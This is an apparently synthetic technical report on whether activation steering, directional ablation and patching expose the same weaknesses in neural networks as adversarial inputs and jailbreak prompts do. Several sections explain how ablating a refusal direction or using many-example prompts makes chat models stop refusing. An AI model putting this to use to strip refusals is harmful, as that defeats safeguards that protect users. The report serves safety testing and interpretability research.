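# Activation Interventions and Adversarial Vulnerability in Neural Networks

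## Two ways to flip a model's output, and what it would mean for them to share a weakness

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the last list determines the answer, such as a label for a photograph or the next word of a reply. Two different methods can change that answer with what looks like very little effort. One alters the input, for instance by shifting the pixels of a photograph so slightly that nobody notices. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces such attacks back to work on spam filters in 2004 and deep image classifiers in 2013. The other method leaves the input alone and alters the numbers in the middle of the computation. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, do this routinely to find out which numbers matter.

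Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, warn against treating the ease of manipulating a model's activations as evidence that prompts can do the same. The question matters for safety testing. If any internal change that makes a chat model drop its rules could also be produced by a prompt, a developer could test the model's activations instead of searching endlessly for bad prompts, and an internal repair would also protect against those prompts. Whether the warning is right depends on what "the same weakness" means, and defining that takes some vocabulary and a little algebra.

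### Activations and the residual stream

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at a given layer and position while processing an input. An image classifier computes its activations starting from pixel values. A language model starts from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector called an embedding for each one.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write each layer as two additions. Attention first adds information from earlier positions, and then a small network called an MLP, which works on each position separately, adds its own output. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score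 for every possible next token. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, a vector inserted at a middle layer can reach the output.

Researchers usually treat a feature, a property of the input that the model represents, as a direction in the model's activation space. A model may store more features than the space has dimensions (superposition), so their directions overlap.

### Adding, removing and swapping

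An activation intervention is any direct change to a model's activations during a run, made to see how the output changes or to control it. Research in this area mostly uses three kinds.

Steering adds a fixed vector v, scaled by a strength λ, to the activation h:

h′ = h + λv

Researchers usually compute v by running the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, averaging the activations over each set, and taking the difference between the averages. Using harmful requests for one set and harmless requests for the other, Arditi and colleagues obtained a refusal direction. Adding this direction makes a chat model refuse, and removing it makes the model stop refusing.

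Removal is the job of directional ablation. For a direction r of length 1, the number rᵀh measures how far h extends along r, and the intervention subtracts exactly that much:

h′ = h − r rᵀh

If h = (2, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8), then rᵀh = 2, and ablation changes the activation to (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r. Steering moves every activation the same distance, whereas ablation moves each one by the size of its component along r. Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and token position, so that the model could not rebuild it in later layers, but added their steering vector at only one layer.

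Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting a chosen activation with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named. Everything the prompts have in common (English, a factual statement about a place) stays fixed. Patching is therefore more precise than setting activations to zero, which disturbs the shared information too.

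Heimersheim and Nanda separate patches that restore a behaviour, which show that an activation is sufficient for it, from patches that break a behaviour, which show that the activation is necessary. The two tests can disagree. If either of two components can produce an answer alone, restoring one is enough to recover the answer, but breaking one changes nothing. Real models have such backup components, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which they made up for about 70% of a disabled component's effect.

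### Adversarial inputs, and who can do what

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered or written to make a model err or break its rules. The definition can be exact for image classifiers. The attacker may change an image up to a maximum distance, under some chosen measure, and succeeds if any image within that distance of the original receives the wrong label.

For chat models, the usual adversarial input is a jailbreak prompt, which gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. Researchers report an attack success rate, the share of test requests on which the attack obtains the forbidden output. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than small changes to images, a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved. A jailbreak prompt may run to several pages and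 need not resemble any innocent prompt, so there is often no "size of the change" to measure.

Access to the model matters as much as the method. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of a system and a black-box attacker as one with little or no knowledge beyond the ability to send queries, with gray-box attackers in between. Activation interventions require more than knowledge, since the person intervening has to change numbers inside the model while it runs. This report therefore uses "white-box access" to mean the ability to read and change a model's internals, and "black-box access" to mean the ability only to send inputs and read outputs. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access, while customers of a closed model have black-box access.

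Input attacks can also draw on white-box access. Attackers used a model's internals to design many of the strongest adversarial inputs, and NIST describes attacks that people build with white-box access to one model and then send to another to which they have only black-box access, meaning they can only query it. An internal attack is an activation intervention chosen to cause the worst output within a size limit, and nobody can carry it out through a text box.

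Continuous attacks, which perturb the token embeddings directly, fall between the two methods. *MixAT* (2025), a paper on defences, distinguishes them from attacks that change the discrete text, but still counts them as attacks on the input. They do enter at the bottom of the network, but they require white-box access, and the vectors they feed in need not match any token's embedding.

### From an internal change to an input change

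A short derivation gives a first approximation of how far a small distance inside the network implies a small distance at the input.

Suppose the difference between two scores decides the output. For a classifier, this could be the right label's score minus the highest score among the wrong labels. For a chat model, it could be the score of a first word that begins a refusal minus the score of one that begins an answer. Near the current activation h, the difference can be treated as linear, wᵀh plus a constant, where w lists how strongly the difference responds to each number in h. The output flips when the difference falls by a margin m.

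An internal change δ alters the score by wᵀδ. For a given length of δ, the score falls fastest when δ points straight against w, and then it falls by ‖w‖ times that length, where ‖w‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length of w. So the smallest internal change that flips the output has size

m / ‖w‖

An attacker at the input cannot choose δ freely. A change ε to the input moves the activation by Jε, where the matrix J (the Jacobian) records how much each activation number moves per unit of each input number. The score then changes by wᵀJε, which is the same as (Jᵀw)ᵀε. The argument of the previous paragraph applies again with Jᵀw in place of w, and the smallest input change has size about

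m / ‖Jᵀw‖

This is the standard estimate for image classifiers in another notation. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (Jakubovitz and Giryes, 2018) estimates the distance to a flip as the gap between two class scores divided by the length of that gap's gradient with respect to the input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that the formula is exact for a fully linear classifier.

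Let m = 2 and w = (3, 4), so ‖w‖ = 5 and the smallest internal change that flips the output has size 0.4. Suppose two networks, A and B, share this w and this margin, and differ only in how their inputs affect their activations. Network A leaves the first input number unchanged and multiplies the second by 0.1, so J = diag(1, 0.1). Network B multiplies both by 0.1, so J is 0.1 times the identity.

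| J | Jᵀw | Smallest internal change | Smallest input change | Where that input change moves the activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 0.1) | (3, 0.4) | 0.4 | about 0.66 | (−0.66, −0.01) |
| 0.1 × identity | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.4 | 4 | (−0.24, −0.32) |

These networks get the same result on an internal test, but one takes an input change about six times as large to flip as the other. In the extreme case, input changes move the activation only at right angles to w, so Jᵀw is zero and no small input change flips the output, even if a small change to the activation would.

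The implication does hold in one direction, from internal robustness to input robustness. Let ‖J‖ be the largest factor by which J stretches any input change. Then ‖Jᵀw‖ is at most ‖J‖ times ‖w‖, so the input distance is at least the internal distance divided by ‖J‖. Increasing the internal distance without letting ‖J‖ grow therefore raises the lower bound on the input distance. This is one reason to hope that latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well under the worst activation perturbations found, also improves robustness at the input. Internal fragility only lowers this bound, so the input distance can still be large. The condition on J matters too. When Jakubovitz and Giryes penalised the Jacobian of an intermediate layer, they generally got less robustness than when they penalised that of the whole network.

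These distances are in different units. If every activation were multiplied by ten and the next layer divided by ten, the network would behave exactly as before, but its internal distance would go from 0.4 to 4. A raw internal distance is therefore meaningful only when compared with how much activations vary without intervention.

Practical interventions are also rarely the smallest possible. In the example, ablating the direction (0.6, 0.8), which is w scaled to length 1, moves the activation (2, 1) by 2, five times as far as a flip requires. Steering at an angle to w also takes a larger move than necessary. A flip takes a move of 2/3 along the first axis, and typically around 64 times the minimum along a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a common width for mid-sized language models.

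At such sizes the straight-line approximation becomes less reliable. It works well for small input perturbations of classifiers, where *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) reports predictions of this kind that closely match experiments. For steering, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured the curvature of the loss around steering vectors in three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Curvature in the sharpest direction was 50 to 3,727 times that in the flattest, depending on model, layer and behaviour. The sharp part of a steering vector made up only 1–5% of its squared length, but steering along that part alone moved behaviour the wrong way on 53–100% of inputs. So m/‖w‖ is a local estimate and predicts the effect of a long steering vector poorly.

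Text adds a further obstacle because tokens, unlike pixels, cannot change by tiny amounts. The formula m/‖Jᵀw‖ describes an ideal change to the embeddings, and the attacker has to find actual tokens that come close to it. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes an attack that keeps a model generating until it hits a limit of 4,000 tokens. The attack worked with a freely chosen embedding but consistently failed after the researchers replaced that embedding with the nearest real tokens, because the rounding error was larger than the attack could tolerate. Discrete tokens do not guarantee safety, however, because an attacker who can rewrite the whole prompt is not limited to small changes and may reach a part of activation space that no local formula describes.

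### Three claims inside "the same weakness"

People who say that internal interventions and adversarial inputs expose the same weakness may mean one of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

On the **same states** reading, interventions produce reachable states, which are activations that some real input could also produce in an unmodified run of the model. Proofs can test this claim directly, and so can searches for an input that reproduces a given activation. *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2015) supports the claim for images by showing that imperceptible changes to a picture can give it internal activations very like those of a natural picture from another class. For text, Mishra and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a steered activation almost surely matches no prompt's activation exactly. However,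 a prompt that produces a similar activation might do just as much harm.

Even patching, which uses only values from real runs, can produce activations outside the natural range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple example. Suppose the natural activations of a class fill a disc of radius 1. If patching combines the first coordinate of a point at the right-hand edge with the second coordinate of a point at the top, the resulting activation is √2 from the centre, outside the disc. They also measured this drift in practice for several methods, including patching along a mean difference and sparse autoencoders (second networks that split activations into many features). Some of the drift is harmless because it doesn't affect later layers, but some activates pathways that natural inputs leave inactive,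 and the output may then look right for the wrong reason.

An intervention and an adversarial input share a mechanism if they flip the output through the same later computation, for example by weakening the same refusal signal. Producing an identical output doesn't show that they do. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained a language model to keep track of a hidden state through a series of moves. When they edited the internal value of that state, the model applied the next move to the edited value in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on another, against about 2% for control edits of the same kind. The edit therefore worked through the model's own computation. They then steered the same model with a vector built by a standard method and got the target answer 64% of the time, although only 6–13% of the vector's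 squared length lay in the part of activation space that held the state.

On ordinary language tasks, Shih and colleagues found that effective steering vectors were 26 and 77 times as long as the median natural change in activation in two settings. They chose those settings because steering worked well there, so the figures don't estimate what is typical, but they show that steering can succeed without recreating a state the model would have reached by itself. Image classifiers can also respond differently to changes in activations and changes in inputs. *APEX* (2026) constructed a case in which two classes had the same input distribution, and noise on the activations steadily shifted probability from one class to the other, while noise on the inputs did not. The most direct evidence about a shared mechanism comes from measuring which activations change during a successful jailbreak, then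 restoring them to see whether the model refuses again. Experiments that combine steering with prompt attacks also help, because they can show whether one can substitute for the other.

A shared weakness could mean that the **same models** give way easily to both internal attacks and adversarial inputs. This claim is about how models rank, so testing it requires many models. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared attacks on activations and weights with prompt attacks on 65 models that had been trained to unlearn hazardous biological knowledge. They found that the success rates of several of the internal attacks correlated with those of the prompt attacks. A correlation like this could have a common cause, such as more thorough safety training, without any shared states or mechanism. A more informative experiment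 would train a model to resist only internal attacks, then count how many prompt attacks still succeed.

The toy networks in the table show that one claim can hold without another. In the network that scales both inputs by a tenth, the smallest input change that flips the output shifts the activation by (−0.24, −0.32), which is also the smallest internal change that flips it. Both attacks reach the same state and act through the same w, yet the input attack needs a change of size 4. In the other network, a much smaller input change is enough, and it shifts the activation by (−0.66, −0.01) instead.

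Which claim matters depends on how it will be used. A reliable correlation, even an unexplained one, could be enough for a company that keeps its weights private and wants early warning of jailbreaks. Someone designing a repair needs to know the mechanism, because otherwise the repair may block a change in activations that no prompt causes. If a model's weights are public, attackers can intervene on its activations directly, so internal fragility is dangerous even if no prompt can exploit it.

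## Proofs about which internal states a prompt can produce

A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is enormous but finite. At a given layer and position, each prompt produces one activation, whose few thousand numbers could in principle take any values. The activations that prompts can produce are therefore separate points in a continuous space. Mishra and colleagues prove that steering almost always puts the model in a state that no prompt can produce.

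### Two prompts almost never share an activation

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a decoder-only transformer almost surely gives different prompts different activations at the last token. In decoder-only transformers, the kind behind chat models, each position can use only the tokens up to and including its own. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random choice of weights before training.

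For two different prompts, let h(θ) be the squared distance between their last-token activations when the model has weights θ. Every component of the transformer is real-analytic, meaning that near any point a power series gives its exact values. Combining analytic functions gives another analytic function, so h is analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which is a set without volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. A single setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different activations rules out the first case. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one by hand, for instance with an attention head that attends almost only to the first token where the prompts differ. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same activation. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, and a finite union of measure-zero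 sets also has measure zero, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

Nikolaou and colleagues show that training cannot push the weights into the bad set in any finite number of gradient descent steps of ordinary size. Each step may stretch or bend a region of weight space, but it cannot flatten a region with volume into one without any.

The theorem has exceptions, such as a model in which two vocabulary entries have exactly the same embedding, and it does not cover rounded arithmetic. Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model they tested. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last, both well above the collision threshold of one millionth.

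They also used the theorem to build an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from its activations. SipIt tries tokens from the vocabulary at the first position until one produces the observed activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 test prompts.

### Adding a vector

Mishra and colleagues add the same vector v at every position of a prompt and ask whether the resulting activation can equal a natural activation of another prompt. The squared distance between the two activations is also analytic, in the weights and v together. At v = 0 it equals the distance in the earlier theorem, which is not zero everywhere. So a steering vector drawn at random produces a match with probability zero.

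Unlike a random vector, a difference-of-means steering vector depends on the same weights as the activations it modifies, and that dependence might conceivably force a steered activation to match one that a prompt produces. Mishra and colleagues note that the vector is a finite sum of activations, so it is also analytic in the weights, and they then need to find only one setting of the weights without a match. In one construction, they switch off every layer and set all the token embeddings to zero, so that the activation at position i is the position vector pᵢ. Steering position i of one prompt onto position k of another would then require v = pₖ − pᵢ. The difference of means takes that value only if every prompt in the first contrast set has length k and every prompt in the second has length i. Real contrast sets mix lengths, so there is no match.

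The proof also assumes that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a contrast set. Chat prompts violate this assumption as worded, because a chat template opens and closes each prompt with the same markers. The violation seems to affect the proof little. In the part about final tokens, endings common to both sets cancel in the difference of means.

Someone could also choose v to be the difference between two activations, so that adding it to one produces the other at that position. Mishra and colleagues prove that adding the same vector at the next position almost surely doesn't produce a match there. In the simplest case, a second match would require pₖ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₁ to equal pₖ − pᵢ, which is false if the position vectors are all at right angles to each other. This result depends on reusing one vector. If a researcher instead overwrites the activations at every position with those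 from another prompt's run, the resulting states are reachable because that prompt produced them.

### Trying to turn steered activations back into text

Mishra and colleagues tested the theory on three chat models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They steered the models away from refusal on ten harmful requests and towards an "evil" persona on ten other questions. SipIt recovered the prompts from natural activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt.

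That failure is less significant than it sounds, because nothing precedes the first position and it therefore has only as many natural activations as the vocabulary has entries. SipIt also assumes that the prompt it is looking for is as long as the original. A longer prompt might still produce a similar state at the last position, which is used to predict the next word, and this test would not find it.

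The researchers then made the algorithm settle for the nearest token at each position. In most cases this gave back the original prompt, which the model answered in its normal, unsteered way. The projection stayed close to the original even at high steering strengths. Geometry explains part of this. Let h be the natural activation, h + v the steered one, and c the activation that a different token would have produced. The different token is nearer to h + v only if

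vᵀ(c − h) > ½‖c − h‖²

A steering vector orthogonal to c − h never meets this condition, whatever its length. Recovering the original prompt therefore suggests that these vectors do not point towards the activations of other tokens, but it does not measure how unusual the steered states are for later layers.

To test longer prompts, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before the test request. In the Llama model, 32 or 64 examples often overcame the refusal, but the natural activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples and moved further away when examples were added. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the distance also rose, but only slightly. Mishra and colleagues conclude that steering and many-example prompts defeat refusal by different means.

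There are reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. An attack counted as successful if the reply contained no stock refusal phrase. One sample reply, to a request for a program that hacks into a network, offers a "social media program to promote a secure network", which is quite unlike what steering produced. The total distance also includes every change that a long prefix makes to an activation, and most of those changes may be unrelated to refusal.

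In a smaller but more revealing test in their appendix, they showed the Llama model a steered answer and told it to copy the text. The model copied it word for word, but its activations at those positions still did not match the steered ones. This shows that different internal states can produce the same output, and an attacker cares about the output. The copying itself gives an attacker nothing, since the harmful text was already in the prompt.

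### An exact match is a lot to ask

The theorems hold for every nonzero steering strength, so they cannot show whether steering has moved an activation far from natural ones or changed it too little to matter. For example, adding a random vector one billionth of a unit long to a natural activation gives a state that, by the theorem for random vectors, almost surely no prompt produces. The model would still give the same answer as before.

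A model's scores vary continuously with its activations, so unless two tokens are tied for first place, all activations close enough to a given one produce the same next word. Directional ablation is an example, although the theorems do not cover it. It sets the activation's component along the refusal direction to exactly zero. A prompt that left a component of 0.0001 would not match the ablated activation exactly, but it would presumably stop the refusal just as well.

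The finite number of prompts also does not settle whether any prompt produces a state in the right region. Covering a ball in 4,096 dimensions with balls a tenth as wide takes at least 10⁴⁰⁹⁶ of them. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are about that many prompts of roughly 800 tokens, and current models accept far longer ones. Real activations cluster, so many regions surely stay empty, but finding out which ones requires measurement. Mishra and colleagues leave approximate closeness to future work. The long steering vectors that Shih and colleagues measured suggest that some steered states are far from natural ones. But a steered state can be far from a natural one and still lie on the same side of the boundary between refusing and answering.

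The gaps also exist only because text is discrete. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that a standard transformer block can produce every output vector if its inputs can be arbitrary vectors. Such a block computes g(x) = x + f(LN(x)), where LN is a normalisation step that keeps its output within a fixed size, so the added term f(LN(x)) is bounded. For any target y, the map that sends x to y − f(LN(x)) therefore sends a large enough ball into itself, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it has a fixed point. At that point x = y − f(LN(x)), which rearranges to g(x) = y.

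Stacking blocks preserves the property, so some sequence of input vectors reproduces any steered state exactly. This matters for continuous attacks on embeddings, which aren't restricted to real tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab stress that the result only proves such vectors exist, and finding them may be infeasible. Mishra and colleagues optimised up to 15 free vectors in front of a fixed prompt and failed to reproduce the steered answers.

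### When a prompt and a vector do the same work

Exact equality is easier to get if one asks for less than a whole activation. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, ask when steering an existing token has the same effect on an attention head as adding a token to the prompt. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors called values, one for each token it can see:

output = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ

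Each token also has a key, a second vector that determines its weight aⱼ. Suppose the prompt's last token has weight 1 and value 2 (a single number, for simplicity), and an added token would have weight 3 and value 6. Together they contribute 1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 20 to the top of the fraction and 4 to the bottom. One token with weight 4 and value 5 would contribute the same amounts. So a steering vector can have the same effect as the added token if it raises the existing token's weight to the sum of the two weights and changes its value to their weighted average, here 20/4 = 5. Zhu and Zhu prove that such a vector exists whenever some direction changes the weight without changing the value.

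The proof of this equivalence starts with a prompt and constructs a vector. Predicting jailbreaks requires the reverse, because a safety tester has a vector and wants to know whether a corresponding prompt exists. The proof also covers only one head at one layer, with everything else held fixed. Matching many heads at once requires conditions that may fail, and Zhu and Zhu do not claim equivalence for the whole model. The constructed vector depends on the prompt and on the position that attends to it. As that position's activation moves away from a certain set, the error can grow in proportion to the distance. In OLMo 3 7B, longer prompts and more steered positions generally made the match worse.

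Ordinary steering vectors resemble the constructed ones to some extent. Zhu and Zhu compared the two for a safety prompt and found positive cosine similarity at every layer they evaluated. They describe the directions as highly correlated in the main text, but only as partially aligned in the appendix that reports the measurement.

Mishra and colleagues analyse a vector that acts at every position. In their behavioural experiments, Zhu and Zhu steered only the last prompt token, or a span of five tokens starting there, then let the model run undisturbed. Across four models and five tasks, this often preserved much of the effect of steering at every position. In one example, a model steered towards safety at a single token wrote "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further steering. Steering therefore does not need to hold a model in unreachable states for the whole answer. The experiments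 do not show whether the effect persists through the altered activations or through the words already written. If it persists through the words, a prompt that gets the model to open its answer in the same way might have much the same effect.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, relate the two methods through their outputs alone. They treat a model as holding a degree of belief in a concept, such as a psychopathic persona. In Bayesian terms, the log-odds of a belief are the prior log-odds plus the evidence. Steering changes the prior and examples in the prompt add evidence, so the effects should add up:

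log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and b is the model's initial leaning. The constant a sets the weight of steering, γ sets the weight of the examples, and α makes each further example count for less. With invented values a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the unsteered model adopts the persona after 36 examples, because √36 cancels the −6. Steering at strength 1 reduces the number of examples needed to 16, and steering at strength 2 reduces it to 4.

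Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to the yes-or-no answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five persona datasets, with up to 128 examples. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's average behaviour at r = 0.98. The formula also predicted the number of examples at which the model adopts the persona (r = 0.97).

Mishra and colleagues reply that the account is a useful abstraction but that the two methods are not equivalent inside the model. Both claims can be true, because an additive formula for the output holds whenever the vector and the examples affect the same final odds, even if they do so by different routes. For estimating risk from prompts, the exchange rate may be the more useful of the two findings, since it measures how much prompting a given amount of steering replaces. However, the formula implies that enough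 examples can always overcome steering, so steering changes how many examples an attacker needs but never whether a successful prompt exists. The tests also only required models to agree or disagree with statements, which is much easier to elicit than detailed forbidden instructions. The pattern broke down under very strong steering, which Bigelow and colleagues suggest pushes activations outside the region where the formula makes sense.

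### Unnatural activations, harmless and harmful

Interpretability researchers intervene on activations to learn how a model normally works, and they worry that they may learn something else if an intervention creates an unnatural state. Grant and colleagues prove that such states are nearly unavoidable when researchers swap individual coordinates between activations. If every possible swap between members of a set gives another member, the set must contain all combinations of its coordinate values, which makes it a box with sides parallel to the axes. In any other shape, such as a disc, some swaps produce points outside it.

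They measured the drift in real models with the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. The drift also exceeded the natural baseline for distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that learns which directions carry a chosen variable and swaps values along them.

Drift that later layers ignore is harmless for many purposes. To show the harmful kind, Grant and colleagues give a small network in which three units feed a score, and any positive score means class A. The researcher adds the difference between the class means to two class B activations:

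| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B case plus the vector | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B case plus the vector | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention appears to succeed because both altered activations now count as class A, but the first is classified that way entirely because of unit 3, which is silent for every natural input. In an extension of the example, a context signal above 0.75 changes the answer to a third class when unit 3 is active, whereas natural inputs never cause this change when the signal is below 1. A researcher who tested only weak context signals would miss this harm.

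Grant and colleagues had no general way to identify the harmful cases. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) propose a method that reruns an intervention while holding each later neuron within the range it shows in natural runs with the same answer. If the model's preference for that answer collapses, the intervention relied on unnatural activity. To test the method, they planted hidden pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters, set so that no test prompt activates them. Switching the pathways off shows which interventions depended on them, so the method's results can be checked against known answers.

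Distance from natural activations was a poor signal of whether an intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen scored each measure by how often it ranked a random wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the two distance measures most similar to those used in earlier work scored between 0.21 and 0.46. Interventions that worked through a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. This is another reason not to treat the growing distances in the many-example experiment as strong evidence about mechanism.

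The new method scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway drove individual neurons outside their natural range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A variant that also accounts for combinations helped in some settings and failed in others.

Interventions found by optimisation were especially prone to using the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models whose planted pathways drove neurons out of range, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task used those pathways. Internal attacks are also found by optimisation, so they may be more likely than a plain difference of means to exploit pathways that no prompt activates.

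The problem looked rare in unmodified models, where at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on out-of-range activity. The exception was in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of DAS's successes on subject–verb agreement looked suspect when Liu and Chen barred it from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The low figure is only partly reassuring, because the same check caught 80–94% of the planted cases with out-of-range neurons but at most 2.6% of those built from unnatural combinations. The tests also covered only grammar and pronouns, so they don't measure how often a vector that removes refusal from a chat model works through a pathway that prompts don't activate.

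## Small models and image classifiers: overlapping features as a cause of vulnerability

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a full-sized model, so it is hard to say why a small change to it had a large effect. Researchers have therefore built small networks in which they choose the features and can read each feature's direction off the weights. These networks offer one reason why internal changes and input changes might expose the same weakness. Features with overlapping directions interfere with one another, whether the interference starts with an input or a steering vector.

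### Why features overlap

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, designed the small network that most of this work builds on. Its input x is a list of feature values, most of them zero. A matrix W compresses the list into a shorter one, h = Wx, and the network then tries to recover the original:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the bias b is an offset that the network learns for each feature. Column i of W is the direction of feature i.

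With five features and only two dimensions, which features the network stored depended on how often they occurred. When all five were always present, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It works for rare features because they seldom occur together, and so seldom interfere with each other. High-dimensional spaces also help, since n dimensions have room for only n directions at right angles but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles.

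The cost is interference. Suppose each feature i has a direction vᵢ of length 1 and a value aᵢ, so that h is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. Reading feature j means measuring how far h extends along vⱼ:

vⱼᵀh = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼᵀvᵢ), summed over all i other than j

The first term is feature j's own value. The other terms come from the other features, each weighted by its overlap with feature j. If all the feature directions were at right angles to each other, the overlaps would be zero and only the first term would remain.

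In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions overlap by about 0.31 and the others by about −0.81. If only feature 1 is present, with value 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of −0.31 removes the two small positive ones but also reduces the true reading to 0.69. This filter works as long as features appear one at a time. If feature 1 is absent but someone sets both of its neighbours to 0.6, its reading is 2 × 0.6 × 0.31, or about 0.37. This is more than the bias removes, so the network's output wrongly shows feature 1 as present.

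### Many small changes, one large effect

An attacker can do the same thing on a larger scale. Suppose a target feature overlaps each of N other features by c, and the attacker may change the feature values by a total Euclidean length of ε. Spread evenly, the budget changes each feature by ε/√N. Each change moves the target's reading by cε/√N, and there are N of them, so the total is

εc√N

With ε = 0.4, c = 0.1 and N = 400, each feature changes by 0.02 and moves the target by 0.002, but together they move it by 0.8. Changing only the target itself would move it by 0.4. The best mixture of the two moves it by ε√(1 + Nc²), or about 0.89. If some of the overlaps are negative, the attacker lowers those features instead of raising them. Natural inputs almost never have hundreds of features that all push the target in the same direction, so a bias tuned to natural inputs gives little protection.

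The smallest change that causes a flip is about m/‖w‖ inside the network and m/‖Jᵀw‖ at the input. Here J is the matrix W, and w is the target's direction, which has length 1. Raising the reading by 0.8 therefore takes an internal change of size 0.8 whether or not features overlap. Overlap raises ‖Jᵀw‖ from 1 to √5, which reduces the smallest sufficient input change from 0.8 to about 0.36. In this model, then, superposition makes the network easier to attack through its input without changing the internal distance. The calculation assumes that the attacker can set feature values directly, whereas someone attacking an image classifier has to produce them by changing pixels.

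### Steering spills over through the same overlaps

Adding λvₖ to an activation raises the reading of feature k by λ, as intended, but it also changes the reading of every other feature j by λ(vⱼᵀvₖ), where vⱼᵀvₖ is the overlap from the interference formula. An attacker uses these overlaps to combine many small changes into one large one, whereas a steering vector makes one large change that the overlaps spread across many features.

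Suppose feature k is steered with a strength of 5 and overlaps each of the same 400 features by 0.1. Each of the 400 readings then shifts by 0.5, and the combined length of these shifts is 0.5 × √400 = 10, twice the intended change. At an ordinary value of 1, feature k would shift each reading by only 0.1, which a bias of −0.2 would remove. The same bias cannot fully remove a shift of 0.5. Long steering vectors can therefore have side effects that the feature never has in normal use, which may be one reason why steering for an unrelated purpose sometimes weakens refusal.

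In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) tried to reduce the spillover in a real language model. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved an upper bound on the unintended change in a model's output. The part of the bound that depends on the intervention is proportional to the square of the intervention's size times the sum of the squared overlaps. They then trained a sparse autoencoder of 65,536 features with a penalty on overlapping directions, inserted it halfway through Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuned the model around it.

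To test the result, they swapped the feature for one male first name with the feature for another while the model solved school arithmetic problems. Across 3,960 cases, the new name appeared in the answer 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest penalty, so reducing the overlap between features clearly helped the intended edit. The evidence that it also limited side effects is weaker. Accuracy on the arithmetic stayed about the same, but a change of name shouldn't affect the sum anyway. The wording shared between the edited answers and the originals rose only from 0.763 to 0.773 on a scale from 0 to 1, and two weaker penalties gave lower scores than no penalty.

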